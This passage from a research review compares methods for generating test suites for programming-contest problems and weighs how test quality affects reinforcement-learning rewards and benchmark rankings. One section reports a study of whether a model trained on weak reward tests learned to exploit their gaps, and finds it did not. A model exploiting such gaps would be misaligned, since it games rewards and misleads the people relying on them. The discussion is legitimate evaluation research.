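Codex's inputs first exposed 746 accepted submissions that gave wrong answers or crashed, failures the official tests had not caught. The researchers removed ten of these because they timed out on the official inputs when rerun, and seven more because they didn't fail reliably. Step 4 removed another 125 and step 5 removed 15, leaving 589, or 2.9% of the sample. Of these, 545 print a wrong answer and 44 crash, and together they cover 74 of the 106 problems. Few are copies of each other, since grouping near-identical source code still leaves 578 groups.

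Some of the faults are simple. One accepted program is meant to find the length of the longest piece of text that occurs twice without overlapping. For the text "aa" the correct answer is 1, but the program prints 0 because it doesn't record a match found only at the first position.

The other four agents each found between 514 and 597 wrong submissions. Together the five found 906, or 4.4% of the sample, including 317 that Codex had missed. An author examined 203 of them by hand and overturned none, which suggests that fewer than 2% of the 906 are correct submissions wrongly flagged.

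Xie and colleagues used the validators to drop 1,094 other submissions that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than they kept. To check whether the validators were too lenient, they had a different model write 62 inputs that had the right format but broke a rule, such as a tree with a cycle. The validators rejected all of them.

The 906 are a minimum for this sample, not an estimate for AtCoder as a whole. The sample contains only 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions for these problems, and the earliest ones may not be typical. The audit also does not count slow programs, because nobody can tell afterwards whether the problem setters meant to reject them.

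The official tests were still better at catching known faults. Xie and colleagues ran every suite on 26,682 rejected submissions that crashed or gave a wrong answer on at least one suite. The official tests caught 93.6% of them, the five agents' tests between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random inputs 82.7%. The official figure is below 100% mainly because some of these programs time out on the official inputs without crashing or giving a wrong answer, and this comparison doesn't count timeouts.

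This comparison favors the official tests, because they had already rejected every program in it. The accepted submissions favor the Codex tests, because the official tests had passed them all. Comparing the 589 programs that only the Codex tests caught with the 1,136 that only the official tests caught therefore doesn't show which kind of suite is better. The two kinds miss different programs, so using both catches more than using either alone.

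### Scores that depend on official verdicts

Suppose a platform has accepted 1,000 programs, of which 29 are wrong, the same proportion that Codex found. Suite A rejects ten of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones, while Suite B rejects five correct programs and 20 wrong ones. Because the official verdicts count all 1,000 programs as correct, the measured rate of wrongful rejection is 1.0% for A and 2.5% for B, which makes the better suite look worse.

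A perfect suite would reject all 29, so its measured true positive rate would be 97.1%. If the share of hidden faults were the 4.4% that all five agents found, the rate would be 95.6%. *UniCode*'s suites accepted 94.5% of officially correct programs, so hidden faults could in principle account for much of the shortfall. But those programs came from Codeforces, where the share of officially correct programs that are wrong may be quite different from the share on AtCoder.

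Wrong labels matter most when comparing good suites. A few per cent of wrong labels can't explain a difference of 20 points in true positive rate, or a suite that rejects nearly every correct program. They could explain a difference of one or two points, particularly if one method writes more demanding tests than the other. Correct programs can also be labelled incorrect if an official test is wrong. Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect official test for a problem at the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a university contest.

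Wrong verdicts more directly affect methods that learn from them. The feedback loop in *CodeContests-O* may weaken a test because the test exposed a hidden fault in a program labelled correct. Deng and colleagues avoid this by rewarding their model for finding a legal input that an officially accepted program fails and a reference solution handles correctly. Their evaluation then counts the accepted program as wrong, and they give two examples.

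A similar rule would work for evaluating test suites. Researchers could examine each accepted program that a suite rejects before counting it as a false rejection. Codex's inputs produced only 746 such cases among 20,375 submissions, few enough to check one by one.

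## Which methods have been compared directly, and what did the comparisons find?

A direct comparison runs several test suites on the same programs and scores them against the same verdicts. Since 2025, several research groups have made such comparisons for contest problems, and four suites appear repeatedly. CodeContests contains AlphaCode's mutated inputs, and TACO contains inputs that GPT-4 wrote directly. CodeContests+ and He and colleagues' HardTests get most of their inputs from generator programs. In every comparison, the researchers tested their own method against others, and theirs usually scored higher.

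### HardTests, TACO and CodeContests

He and colleagues compared HardTests with the two older suites on 653 AtCoder problems and 600 Codeforces problems. Three language models each wrote ten programs per problem. The researchers also used human submissions with known verdicts, ten for each of 800 Codeforces problems. The table gives averages over the difficulty levels for two of the models and for the human submissions.

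| Programs written by | Measure | HardTests | TACO | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Precision | 79.21% | 61.00% | 51.64% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Correct programs accepted | 91.69% | 78.97% | 85.98% |
| GPT-4o | Precision | 93.22% | 87.75% | 84.66% |
| GPT-4o | Correct programs accepted | 96.47% | 75.44% | 88.96% |
| People | Precision | 79.08% | 81.47% | 77.88% |
| People | Correct programs accepted | 93.03% | 80.77% | 86.26% |

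HardTests beats TACO in precision by 18 points on the small model's programs and by about five on GPT-4o's, but is slightly behind on human programs. Its lead in accepting correct programs is steadier, at 12 to 21 points, and some of that lead comes from its checkers. For example, one AtCoder problem asks for T divided by X and allows an error of 0.001. A correct program that prints ten decimal places fails TACO's tests, which compare text, but passes HardTests' checker, which measures the error.

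On the hardest AtCoder problems, precision for the 7B model's programs was 58.33% with HardTests, 26.00% with TACO and 13.64% with CodeContests' mutation method. The researchers rebuilt the mutation method because CodeContests has very few AtCoder problems. These percentages again fit very small counts: 14 correct and 10 wrong programs passing with HardTests, 13 correct and 37 wrong with TACO, and 15 correct and 95 wrong with the mutation method.

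The Codeforces figures need more caution. To get official verdicts, the researchers submitted half of the programs on which the three suites disagreed, but only about 5% of those on which the suites agreed. They describe no correction for this uneven sampling. Without one, disputed programs count far too heavily, which probably lowers every suite's measured precision and widens the gaps between suites.

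HardTests also compares its tests with three tools from ordinary software testing, each on a small set of programs. One, AFL++, finds crashes by feeding a program random variations of its input. On 53 programs, it had a precision of 70.00% and accepted only 30.43% of the correct programs, because most of its inputs were invalid. HardTests had a precision of 100% and accepted 86.96% of the correct programs. Another tool, TrickCatcher, uses a language model to write variants of a program and compares their outputs. Its precision was 75.76% on 209 programs, compared with 96.43% for HardTests.

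SymPrompt prompts a model for inputs that together run every path through the code. In a comparison on 163 programs, 62.28% of the programs that passed its tests were correct, against 95.77% for HardTests. SymPrompt's tests rejected none of the 36 programs that were too slow. On a problem about trees with up to 100,000 nodes, its largest test tree had eight nodes. SymPrompt accepted slightly more of the correct programs (94.67% against 90.67%). On the tree problem, a correct program ran just over the time limit on HardTests' large inputs.

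### CodeContests+ and the number of usable problems

Wang and colleagues compared CodeContests+ with the original CodeContests on 10,166 problems, using the 1.72 million labelled submissions described earlier. They measured the true positive rate and true negative rate for each problem, then counted the problems where both rates were above a threshold, such as 90%. This measure suits dataset builders, who can drop the problems that miss the threshold and keep the rest.

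The largest version of CodeContests+, with about 98 tests per problem, had almost twice as many usable problems as CodeContests. The smallest version had over 80% more usable problems than CodeContests, with only a quarter as many tests per problem (25).

Much of the gain must come from the roughly 4,000 problems where the old tests rejected nearly every correct program. CodeContests+ fixed two causes of this by validating the inputs and adding checkers, but the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. It also doesn't show that the new inputs are better at catching wrong programs.

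### AutoCode and four rivals

*AutoCode* reports the widest comparison on shared problems, covering 7,538 that appear in all four older datasets. Each problem has 13 correct and 13 wrong human submissions, for a total of 195,988 submissions. OpenAI's o3 wrote the new tests.

| Suite | Consistency with official verdicts | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |
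| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| TACO | 80.7% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% |

The margins of error are 0.3 points or less. AutoCode has the lowest rates of rejecting correct programs and accepting wrong ones, so it would come first with any mix of the two. The order of the other methods depends on the mix. If only a quarter of the programs were correct, CodeContests+ would move from fourth place to second, with a consistency of about 85.7%, and HardTests would fall to fourth with 84.5%.

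CodeContests accepts fewer wrong programs than any suite except AutoCode, but it also rejects nearly half of the correct ones, so the first result is not evidence that its inputs are good.

On shared problems, *AutoCode*'s test suites lead HardTests by about ten points in consistency. The paper's abstract suggests a gap of 18 points by comparing suites that "approach 99% consistency" with less than 81% for HardTests. The higher figure, 98.7%, comes from a different set of 720 recent Codeforces problems, on which the researchers did not run any other methods because the code for generating those methods' tests was not public.

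The second set also used tests written by GPT-5 instead of o3. Language models had written its 33 programs per problem, and a quarter of these programs were correct, compared with half in the first set. The false rejection rate fell from 14.1% to 1.2%, even though the researchers consider the newer problems harder to write tests for. Better models may explain part of the drop, and flaws in the older problems or their labels may explain some of the rest.

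The remaining errors were concentrated in relatively few of the 720 problems. The tests matched all 33 official verdicts for 85.6% of the problems. If the errors had been spread at random, that share would have been about 65%.

### The same suites in other hands

*CodeContests-O* scored three of the same suites on about 11 million solutions and got quite different results. The table shows the share of correct human programs that each suite rejected, according to three papers.

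| Suite | He and colleagues | *AutoCode* | *CodeContests-O* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests | 7.0% | 25.8% | 31.9% |
| CodeContests+ | Not tested | 31.6% | 14.3% to 16.2% |
| TACO | 19.2% | 26.9% | Not tested |
| CodeContests | 13.7% | 46.3% | 14.8% |

HardTests rejects fewer correct programs than CodeContests+ in one paper and about twice as many in another. The share of correct programs that CodeContests rejects also varies by more than 30 percentage points between papers. The papers used different problems and programs, but differences this large suggest that how each group ran the tests also matters.

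*CodeContests-O* suggests that HardTests focuses too much on edge cases. But a legal edge case with the right expected output can fail a correct program only if the program runs out of time or memory. This could happen on a slower machine, since HardTests contains many large inputs. Correct programs would also fail if the tests were run without their checkers, which about a quarter of the problems need.

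Checkers may also explain the better result for CodeContests, which was released without them. *CodeContests-O* reports that adding a checker raised the share of correct programs accepted for every suite in its comparison. The paper also excluded supposedly correct solutions that failed the public examples. Neither paper measures how much these choices contribute to the disagreement, so the ranking of HardTests and CodeContests+ remains unsettled.

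The new suite in that comparison accepted 89.35% of correct programs and rejected 90.30% of wrong ones, with about 40 tests per problem. The largest version of CodeContests+ had more than twice as many tests, but accepted 83.84% of correct programs and rejected 89.35% of wrong ones. However, the labelled solutions used to measure these rates had also been used to improve the new tests. Before that feedback, the tests GPT-5 wrote already scored 86.04% and 89.42% on the same two measures, so the feedback added 3.3 and 0.9 points.

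The abstract of the published version is also easy to misread. It gives margins of 4.30 and 8.78 points over CodeContests and CodeContests+, "respectively", but in the detailed results, 4.30 points is the lead over a mid-sized version of CodeContests+ in accepting correct programs, and 8.78 points is the lead over CodeContests in rejecting wrong ones.

### A coding agent on fresh Codeforces problems

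In August 2026, Xie and colleagues compared a coding agent with reproductions of older methods on 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in January 2026, so it could not have memorised the problems. Every other method that needed a language model also used Opus 4.8. The test outputs came from three accepted human solutions, and each problem had one validator that removed illegal inputs generated by any method.

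The table shows the average share of 63 faulty programs that a random selection of each method's inputs caught.

| Source of the inputs | 1 input | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 22.3% | 85.3% | 95.2% |
| CodeContests+ | 20.5% | 72.5% | 80.9% |
| EvalPlus-style mutation | 12.3% | 62.5% | 71.1% |
| CodeContests mutation | 7.5% | 40.3% | 50.5% |
| Random generator | 17.5% | 37.7% | 45.3% |

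With 50 inputs, the agent caught 60 of the faulty programs and CodeContests+ caught about 51, a difference of 14.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 33.1). With 20 inputs, the difference was 12.9 points (95% interval −1.1 to 35.1), which does not clearly show a difference between the two methods. The intervals are wide because there are few faulty programs and they come from only 41 problems.

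Language models made 1,964 attempts at the problems, and 596 of the resulting programs compiled and passed the public examples. The researchers counted 63 of these as faulty because a legal input from at least one method made them fail. Faulty programs that every method missed are excluded, so 95.2% is a share of the detected faulty programs. At least one method other than the agent caught each of the 63, so the selection did not favour the agent by including faults that only it found.

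The older methods were at some disadvantage in this comparison. AlphaCode's researchers could mutate private tests as well as public ones, but only the public examples were available here, and the EvalPlus-style method lacked Python's type information. However, both mutation methods could keep generating until they had up to 60 legal inputs per problem, while the agent averaged 43.8.

The comparison also equalised the number of inputs but not the work spent generating them. The agent took about 30 turns and 7.7 minutes per problem, while CodeContests+ used one model call with up to two retries. Xie and colleagues did not run HardTests, TACO or AutoCode, so the agent's lead over CodeContests+ can't be combined with the earlier results to rank the agent against AutoCode.

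### Is it the agent or the model?

To separate the agent's effect from the model's, Xie and colleagues compared a simpler agent with single calls to the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. This experiment, mentioned earlier, used 19 problems with 62 faulty programs. Both methods had the same information, nearly the same checklist of input types and the option of writing generators, but only the agent could run code and revise its inputs.

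| Source of 50 inputs | Faulty programs caught | Agent's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 90.3% | |
| Mixture of four single calls | 79.0% | 11.3 points (−10.2 to 33.9) |
| One single call, average of four | 66.5% | 23.8 points (7.4 to 41.7) |
| CodeContests+, average of four runs | 41.4% | 48.9 points (35.9 to 62.3) |

The agent clearly beats a single call but not the mixture, so its advantage over a single call may come from variety alone. A shortage of large inputs doesn't explain the single calls' worse results, since between 41% and 55% of their legal inputs were of the maximum size, compared with 18% of the agent's.

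The four runs of CodeContests+ caught 15.8%, 56.2%, 67.7% and 25.9% of the programs. On four of the 19 problems, the model wrote a generator whose inputs its own validator rejected, which could leave a run with no inputs for that problem. This never happened with Claude Opus, but the main comparison used only one run of CodeContests+, so its 80.9% might also change in another run.

### How much depends on the base model?

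Few of the other comparisons use the same model for every method. HardTests used GPT-4o to write its tests, AutoCode used o3 in its main comparison, and CodeContests-O used GPT-5. CodeContests+ did not disclose its model.

He et al. measured the effect of model choice by running their own method with four models on 500 AtCoder problems. At difficulty level 4, precision was 76.83% with Qwen3-Coder, 84.18% with GPT-4o, 87.11% with Kimi K2 and 93.21% with Claude 4 Sonnet. A newer model can therefore improve a test suite as much as a better method might.

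Prompts also affect how well a method performs. In the ablation on the 720 Codeforces problems, *AutoCode* rejected 2.9% of correct programs without its optimised prompts, compared with 1.2% for the full system. Removing any one of the three strategies for choosing inputs changed that rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Researchers who reproduce another method with hastily written prompts may therefore underestimate it.

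A comparison by Zhang and colleagues, also from August 2026, used a common setup but judged the tests indirectly. They trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems, with roughly 40 tests per problem from one of five sources, and measured how well it then solved LiveCodeBench problems. Four of the sources led to scores within a point of each other: 65.25% with HardTests' method, 65.41% with CodeContests+, 65.75% with tests that a model wrote directly and that were then checked against a correct solution, and 66.21% with CodeContests-O. The researchers' own tests, which target almost correct programs, led to a score of 67.84% with the same kind of reward.

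### The sources of expected outputs

In all these comparisons, every method gets its expected outputs from trusted programs. We can therefore learn something about inputs, validators and checkers from the results, but we can't tell whether it is better to get expected outputs from a vote, a brute-force solution or a model that writes them itself.

He and colleagues made one of the few comparisons without trusted programs, on 165 AtCoder problems with 50 sample solutions each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tests in two ways:

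- For AceCoder, an existing method, it wrote 20 inputs with their outputs. A stronger model then wrote a program, and the method discarded every test that this program failed, along with any problem left with fewer than five tests.
- For the alternative, it wrote a brute-force solution, a validator and ten generators of small edge cases. It also wrote one input of the maximum size, which has no expected output. A program passes that test if it prints anything within the time limit.

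The last test gets around a limit of brute force by catching slow programs such as S even when the correct answer is unknown, but it can't catch a wrong answer on a large input.

AceCoder's tests accepted 32.49% of wrong programs, while the brute-force tests accepted 17.67%. Their false rejection rates were almost equal, at 2.59% and 2.19%, so the directly written outputs that passed the filter caused few extra rejections. The larger difference, in how many wrong programs were accepted, probably comes from the inputs. On one problem that allowed lists of up to 100,000 items, none of AceCoder's lists had more than five. A program that tries every pair of items passed AceCoder's tests but would have failed on a maximum-size input.

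Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in the experiment described earlier that voting beat direct writing on the same inputs. However, they used a small model on easy problems and measured only how well the tests ranked programs. UniCode's ablation isolates the effect of using brute force to filter voters, but its comparison of brute force with voting uses different inputs for each.

The next table orders the main methods by how much correct code they need. Where a result has two percentages, the first is the share of correct programs accepted and the second is the share of wrong programs rejected. Rows are comparable only if they use the same problems and programs. For example, AceCoder's tests accept a larger share of correct programs than AutoCode's, but they had easier inputs and different problems, and AceCoder had already discarded the problems where too few tests remained.

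| Method | Correct code it needs | Truth used for scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCoder, outputs written directly and then filtered | None | Verdicts on 165 AtCoder problems | 97.4% and 67.5% |
| Brute force with one maximum-size input | None | The same 165 problems | 97.8% and 82.3% |
| rStar-Coder, agreement between whole solutions | None | Reference solutions for 64 problems | 96.8% of outputs right |
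| X-Coder, vote of eight solutions on each input | None | Known outputs for 500 TACO problems | 94.7% of outputs right |
| UniCode, brute force and then a vote | None | Official verdicts on 80 Codeforces problems | 94.5% and 86.0% |
| *AutoCode* | One reference solution | Official verdicts on 7,538 shared problems | 85.9% and 96.3% |
| CodeContests+ | At least one correct solution | The same 7,538 problems | 68.4% and 91.4% |
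| HardTests | Two human solutions that agree | The same 7,538 problems | 74.2% and 87.9% |
| TACO | 30 correct solutions | The same 7,538 problems | 73.1% and 88.5% |
| CodeContests | 30 correct solutions | The same 7,538 problems | 53.7% and 92.3% |
| Coding agent of Xie and colleagues | One solution to write the inputs, three to supply the outputs | Agreement of accepted solutions on 41 Codeforces problems | 95.2% of 63 faulty programs caught |
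| *CodeContests-O* | A reference solution and many others labelled correct or wrong | Labels of about 11 million solutions | 89.4% and 90.3% |

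## What do better tests change in training and in benchmark scores?

When a model learns to write code by reinforcement learning, the verdicts of a test suite become its rewards. He and colleagues give a program a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, while Wang and colleagues use +1 and −1. The scale makes no difference, because both groups compare each reward R with the rewards of the model's other attempts at the same problem. A program's advantage is

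A = (R − mean) / standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write such a program again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for *Maximum Subarray Sum*. Two are correct, two are copies of Z (which fails on all-negative lists), and four fail every test.

| Test suite | Correct programs | Copies of Z | The other four |
|---|---|---|---|
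| Every verdict is right | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| No all-negative list | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| An all-negative list with 0 as the expected output | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| An illegal input that every program fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a false acceptance teaches the model to write Z and weakens the training signal for correct programs. In the third, a false rejection trains the model away from the right answer. In the last row, the model learns nothing, because a problem is useful in this kind of training only if its attempts earn different rewards, as *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) points out. This probably happens on most of the roughly 4,000 CodeContests problems whose tests reject nearly every correct program.

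Tests that reject more incorrect solutions can also reject more correct ones. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra generated tests cut false positives from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.52%. The researchers considered that acceptable for a hard problem. On another problem, the generated inputs were so large that most correct solutions timed out. The researchers therefore remove the worst generated tests first and limit how many correct solutions a suite may fail.

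### Three experiments with HardTests

He et al. trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 5,000 problems that appear in both HardTests and TACO. Both runs had the same settings, with the tests from HardTests in one and from TACO in the other. The researchers then evaluated both models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems using pass@1, the average chance that one attempt is correct, and pass@10, the share of problems where at least one of ten attempts is correct.

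| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

With 105 problems, the pass@10 scores correspond to 59, 60 and 68 problems solved, so HardTests leads TACO by eight problems. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the sets of problems solved by the two models overlap. If the HardTests model solved everything the TACO model did plus eight more, chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. If it solved twelve problems that the TACO model missed but missed four that the TACO model solved, the probability would be about 8%. Neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs, and He and colleagues compare only one run with each set of tests. Training with the better tests raised the original model's pass@1 score by less than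 a point.

The second experiment was self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own answers. Qwen3-4B wrote five answers to each problem, and the researchers picked 4,989 problems where at least one answer passed HardTests' tests and at least one failed. They fine-tuned the model on one answer per problem and compared three ways of choosing that answer.

| Answers used for training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
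|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Failed the tests | 34.00% | 54.92% |
| Chosen at random | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Passed the tests | 36.00% | 60.00% |

Training on passing answers gave the best result of the three, but it still lowered pass@1. Training on random answers, some of which passed, gave a lower pass@1 than training on answers that all failed, which makes little sense unless differences of about a point are noise. The experiment also did not include a training set filtered with TACO's tests, so it supports filtering but can't show that filtering needs tests as good as these.

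The third experiment, which appeared only in the first version of the paper (May 2025), tested distillation, where a small model trains on answers from a stronger "teacher" model. Training on 46,600 unfiltered examples worked better than training on 13,000 that had passed the tests, and He and colleagues concluded that test quality matters less in this setting. But the unfiltered set was also 3.6 times as large, so a random 13,000 of its examples would have been a fairer comparison. It's still plausible that filtering matters less here, because a strong teacher makes fewer mistakes and a wrong program can come with mostly sound reasoning.

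### Larger models and repeated runs

Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a much larger model, based on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained it on the same problems, using tests from either CodeContests or CodeContests+, and averaged the results of 15 attempts at each LiveCodeBench problem.

| Difficulty | CodeContests | CodeContests+ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
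| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The model trained with the new tests scored higher at every difficulty level, though by only 1.1 points on hard problems. Averaging 15 attempts removes most of the random variation in a model's answers but none of the variation between training runs, and the paper gives one result per dataset. The researchers also trained on problems selected because the new tests accept at least 90% of correct programs and reject at least 90% of wrong ones. They made no such selection for the old tests, so the gain combines the effects of the new tests and the filtering.

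*CodeContests-O* reports that Qwen2.5-7B improved by 9.52% on LiveCodeBench. The abstract of the published version attributes this to "fine-tuning" on the dataset, while an earlier version describes using the tests as rewards in reinforcement learning. Neither summary gives the starting score. If the gain is measured against the model before this training, it includes everything the model learned from practising on the problems, which it might also have learned with worse tests. The comparison by Zhang, Yan and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this problem. In that comparison, the tests of *CodeContests-O* led those of CodeContests+ by less than a point.

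The most careful experiment found almost no effect from better tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 MBPP problems. One version's rewards came from MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from the roughly one hundred per problem that EvalPlus added. Zhang fixed the analysis in advance and ran each version five times. On problems outside the training set, the version trained with the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

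The weaker tests rewarded wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 47.57% were wrong. However, the share of such programs didn't grow after the first training steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong outputs. This suggests that training didn't teach the model to exploit the gaps in the tests, at least within 400 steps.

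A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors may do more harm than random ones. According to Zhang, earlier work found that training tolerates up to 15% of verdicts being flipped at random, because the errors average out. In arithmetic experiments that Zhang reviews, systematic false acceptances held training back or made it collapse.

Zhang's result doesn't contradict that of He and colleagues, who used a different model and different problems. False acceptances and false rejections may also matter differently. Adding tests to MBPP mainly removes false acceptances, whereas TACO's original tests fail about a fifth of correct programs, so replacing them also removes many false rejections. Together, the experiments make it likely that better tests help on contest problems, but they don't establish by how much, since a lead of one or two points from a single run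 could easily disappear in a second one.

### Scores fall, and neighbours change places

The effect on benchmarks is easier to measure, because researchers can judge the same programs with and without certain tests. Zheng and colleagues did this for UniCode, which uses random, adversarial and tricky inputs. For each model, they report how far the score falls when they add one kind of input to the other two. Undoing that fall gives the score the model would have had without those inputs. The scores here cover six of the 21 leaderboard entries.

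| Model | All inputs | Without random | Without adversarial | Without tricky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 67.7% | 70.0% | 73.3% | 76.6% |
| o4-mini (medium effort) | 66.1% | 68.8% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.6% | 58.8% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 49.8% | 51.8% | 54.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.5% | 46.7% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

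Across all 21 entries, the random inputs lower the score by an average of 2.0 points, the adversarial inputs by 7.2 and the tricky inputs by 7.5, although only ten of the 50 inputs per problem are tricky. The random inputs catch more programs than the 2.0 points suggest, but the other 30 inputs catch most of the same ones.

Better tests change the ranking much less than the scores. The 21 entries form 210 pairs. Adding the random inputs reverses the order of none of these pairs, adding the tricky ones reverses three, and adding the adversarial ones reverses 11. Without the adversarial inputs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be ninth and DeepSeek-V3.1 twelfth, and adding those inputs swaps their positions. The entries in each reversed pair are at most 4.3 points apart on the full suite, and with 492 problems a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. EvalPlus's added tests had a similar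 effect on HumanEval, where two open models moved past ChatGPT by a few problems.

Some of the drop in scores may come from errors in the tests. Wrong expected outputs lower scores, as well-chosen inputs do, and UniCode's suites rejected 5.5% of officially correct programs in the check on human submissions.

### Can a benchmark with wrong tests still rank models?

Zheng and colleagues argue that a small number of faulty problems does little harm. Let α be the share of faulty problems, p a model's true success rate on the sound ones, and q its success rate on the faulty ones. The expected score is

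(1 − α)p + αq,

which differs from p by α|q − p|, and so never by more than α. In their example, 6% of the problems are faulty, and the model solves 80% of the sound ones and passes 50% of the faulty ones. Its expected score is 78.2%, only 1.8 points too low. With 500 problems, ordinary sampling error adds up to about 3.6 points in either direction. If α and q are known, one can also work backwards from the score to p.

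This bounds the error in one model's score. A ranking depends on the difference between two models, A and B, which is

(1 − α)(p_A − p_B) + α(q_A − q_B).

If both models do equally well on the faulty problems, the second term is zero, so the measured gap is slightly smaller than the true gap but the models' order stays the same. If their scores on those problems can differ by any amount, the order is guaranteed only when the true gap is larger than α/(1 − α), which is 6.4 points when α is 6%. Many adjacent models on the leaderboard are separated by less than that.

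The argument for rankings therefore holds only if faulty problems affect all models equally. This is doubtful because UniCode's expected outputs come from programs that models wrote, and such programs often share mistakes. A model that makes the same mistake passes the faulty problem, while a better model fails it. Suppose A solves 70% of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones, and B solves 68% of the sound ones and half of the faulty ones. If 6% of the problems are faulty (α = 6%), B scores 66.9% and ranks above A, which scores 65.8%.

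The calculation also treats every other problem as free of errors, but UniCode's suites accepted 14% of wrong programs in the check on human submissions. If that rate applied to every model, a model that solved nothing would still score about 14%. Llama-3.3-8B scored 5.5%, so wrong programs from weak models must be easier to catch than those from people. The error rate evidently depends on the source of the program, so it is harder to correct for.

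Zheng and colleagues offer other evidence that the ranking is sound. UniCode's scores correlate above 0.9 with those on LiveCodeBench. When they had DeepSeek-R1 write the problems instead of o4-mini, six models ranked in the same order. But those six models' scores ranged from about 13% to 72%, and models that far apart are easy to rank correctly. Neither check gives much evidence that the benchmark correctly orders models with similar scores.

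They recommend having people check a random sample of problems to put a limit on α, and running trivial programs to see how often a worthless answer passes. The second check would not reveal the shared mistakes described above, because a trivial program doesn't make them.

### AetherCode: experts finish the suite

A more expensive alternative is to let models write most of the tests and pay experts to find what they missed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *AetherCode* for 456 problems from major contests, including olympiads for school students and the ICPC for universities. They collected more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least five correct and 20 wrong ones per problem.

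The generator and validator agents from CodeContests+ wrote the first tests, and people corrected the validators. These tests accepted every correct solution and rejected 89.9% of the wrong ones. The researchers then recruited 67 competitive programmers to write inputs that would break the wrong solutions, which raised the rejection rate to 100%. After that, a smaller team of ICPC gold medallists with experience in setting problems reviewed every suite. They added missing cases and wrote more wrong and slow solutions to try against the tests. The finished suites average about 47 tests, roughly as many as UniCode's.

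The experts wrote their tests to reach 100% on these same wrong solutions, so the figure doesn't measure how well the tests catch new mistakes. Even if a problem's 20 wrong solutions had been a fresh random sample, catching all of them would be compatible with missing up to 14% of others. The second team's review is meant to cover this gap, especially for problems with fewer than 50 wrong solutions, but the paper gives no error rate for it. The main results include only scores on the finished suites, so readers can't tell from them whether the experts' tests changed the order of the models.

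The best model in the paper, o4-mini at high effort, solved 35.5% of the problems in one attempt. Such scores are now out of date. As of November, two models score 100% on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics on the *IOI* (2026) leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. The top score on its *LiveCodeBench* (2026) was 90.52% in September, and the company no longer runs that benchmark on new models.

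Faulty tests account for a larger share of a model's failures as its score rises. Suppose the tests for 6% of a benchmark's problems reject every correct program. A model that solves 20% of the other problems scores 18.8% overall, and the faulty tests account for about one in 14 of its failures. A model that solves 96% of the other problems scores 90.2%, and the faulty tests account for about six in ten of its failures.

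## Do the methods work beyond self-contained programs?

Solutions to contest problems are easier to test than ordinary software. The problem statement gives complete rules, the program reads text and prints text, many people have already submitted correct solutions, and a brute-force program can often solve small cases. A typical software project has hundreds of files, loosely worded bug reports and a single fix for each bug.

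The best-known benchmarks for such work are based on SWE-bench, which uses resolved bug reports and requests ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue and the repository (the project's code) as it was before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to that code). The hidden tests come from the developers' own fix. Some fail on the original code and must pass once the patch is applied, and others check that existing features still work. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that human reviewers approved, and SWE-Bench Pro has 731 harder public tasks in four programming languages.

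### The four sources of expected outputs in a repository

An issue usually has only one reference solution, the developers' patch, so nobody can check whether several references agree. The patch also contains choices that the issue didn't require. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which had different code from the developers' patch.

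Coding agents can supply many candidate patches for a majority vote, but a test that calls a function by name works only on patches that use that name. The agents also read the same vague issue, so they may misread it in the same way.

**Brute force.** Trying every possibility can find a largest sum, but it can't determine what an error message should say.

A model can still write tests directly, without any correct code to work from. But a test in a repository has to create the right objects and call the right functions, so the model usually needs to see the project's code, including the part that may be faulty.

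In practice, most work on these benchmarks relies on the developers' patch and adds people or models to judge the disagreements.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench. The model first finds the files, functions and lines where a new test belongs, then writes 61 versions. If an agent's patch and the developers' patch behave differently on a new test, two of the researchers examine the case.

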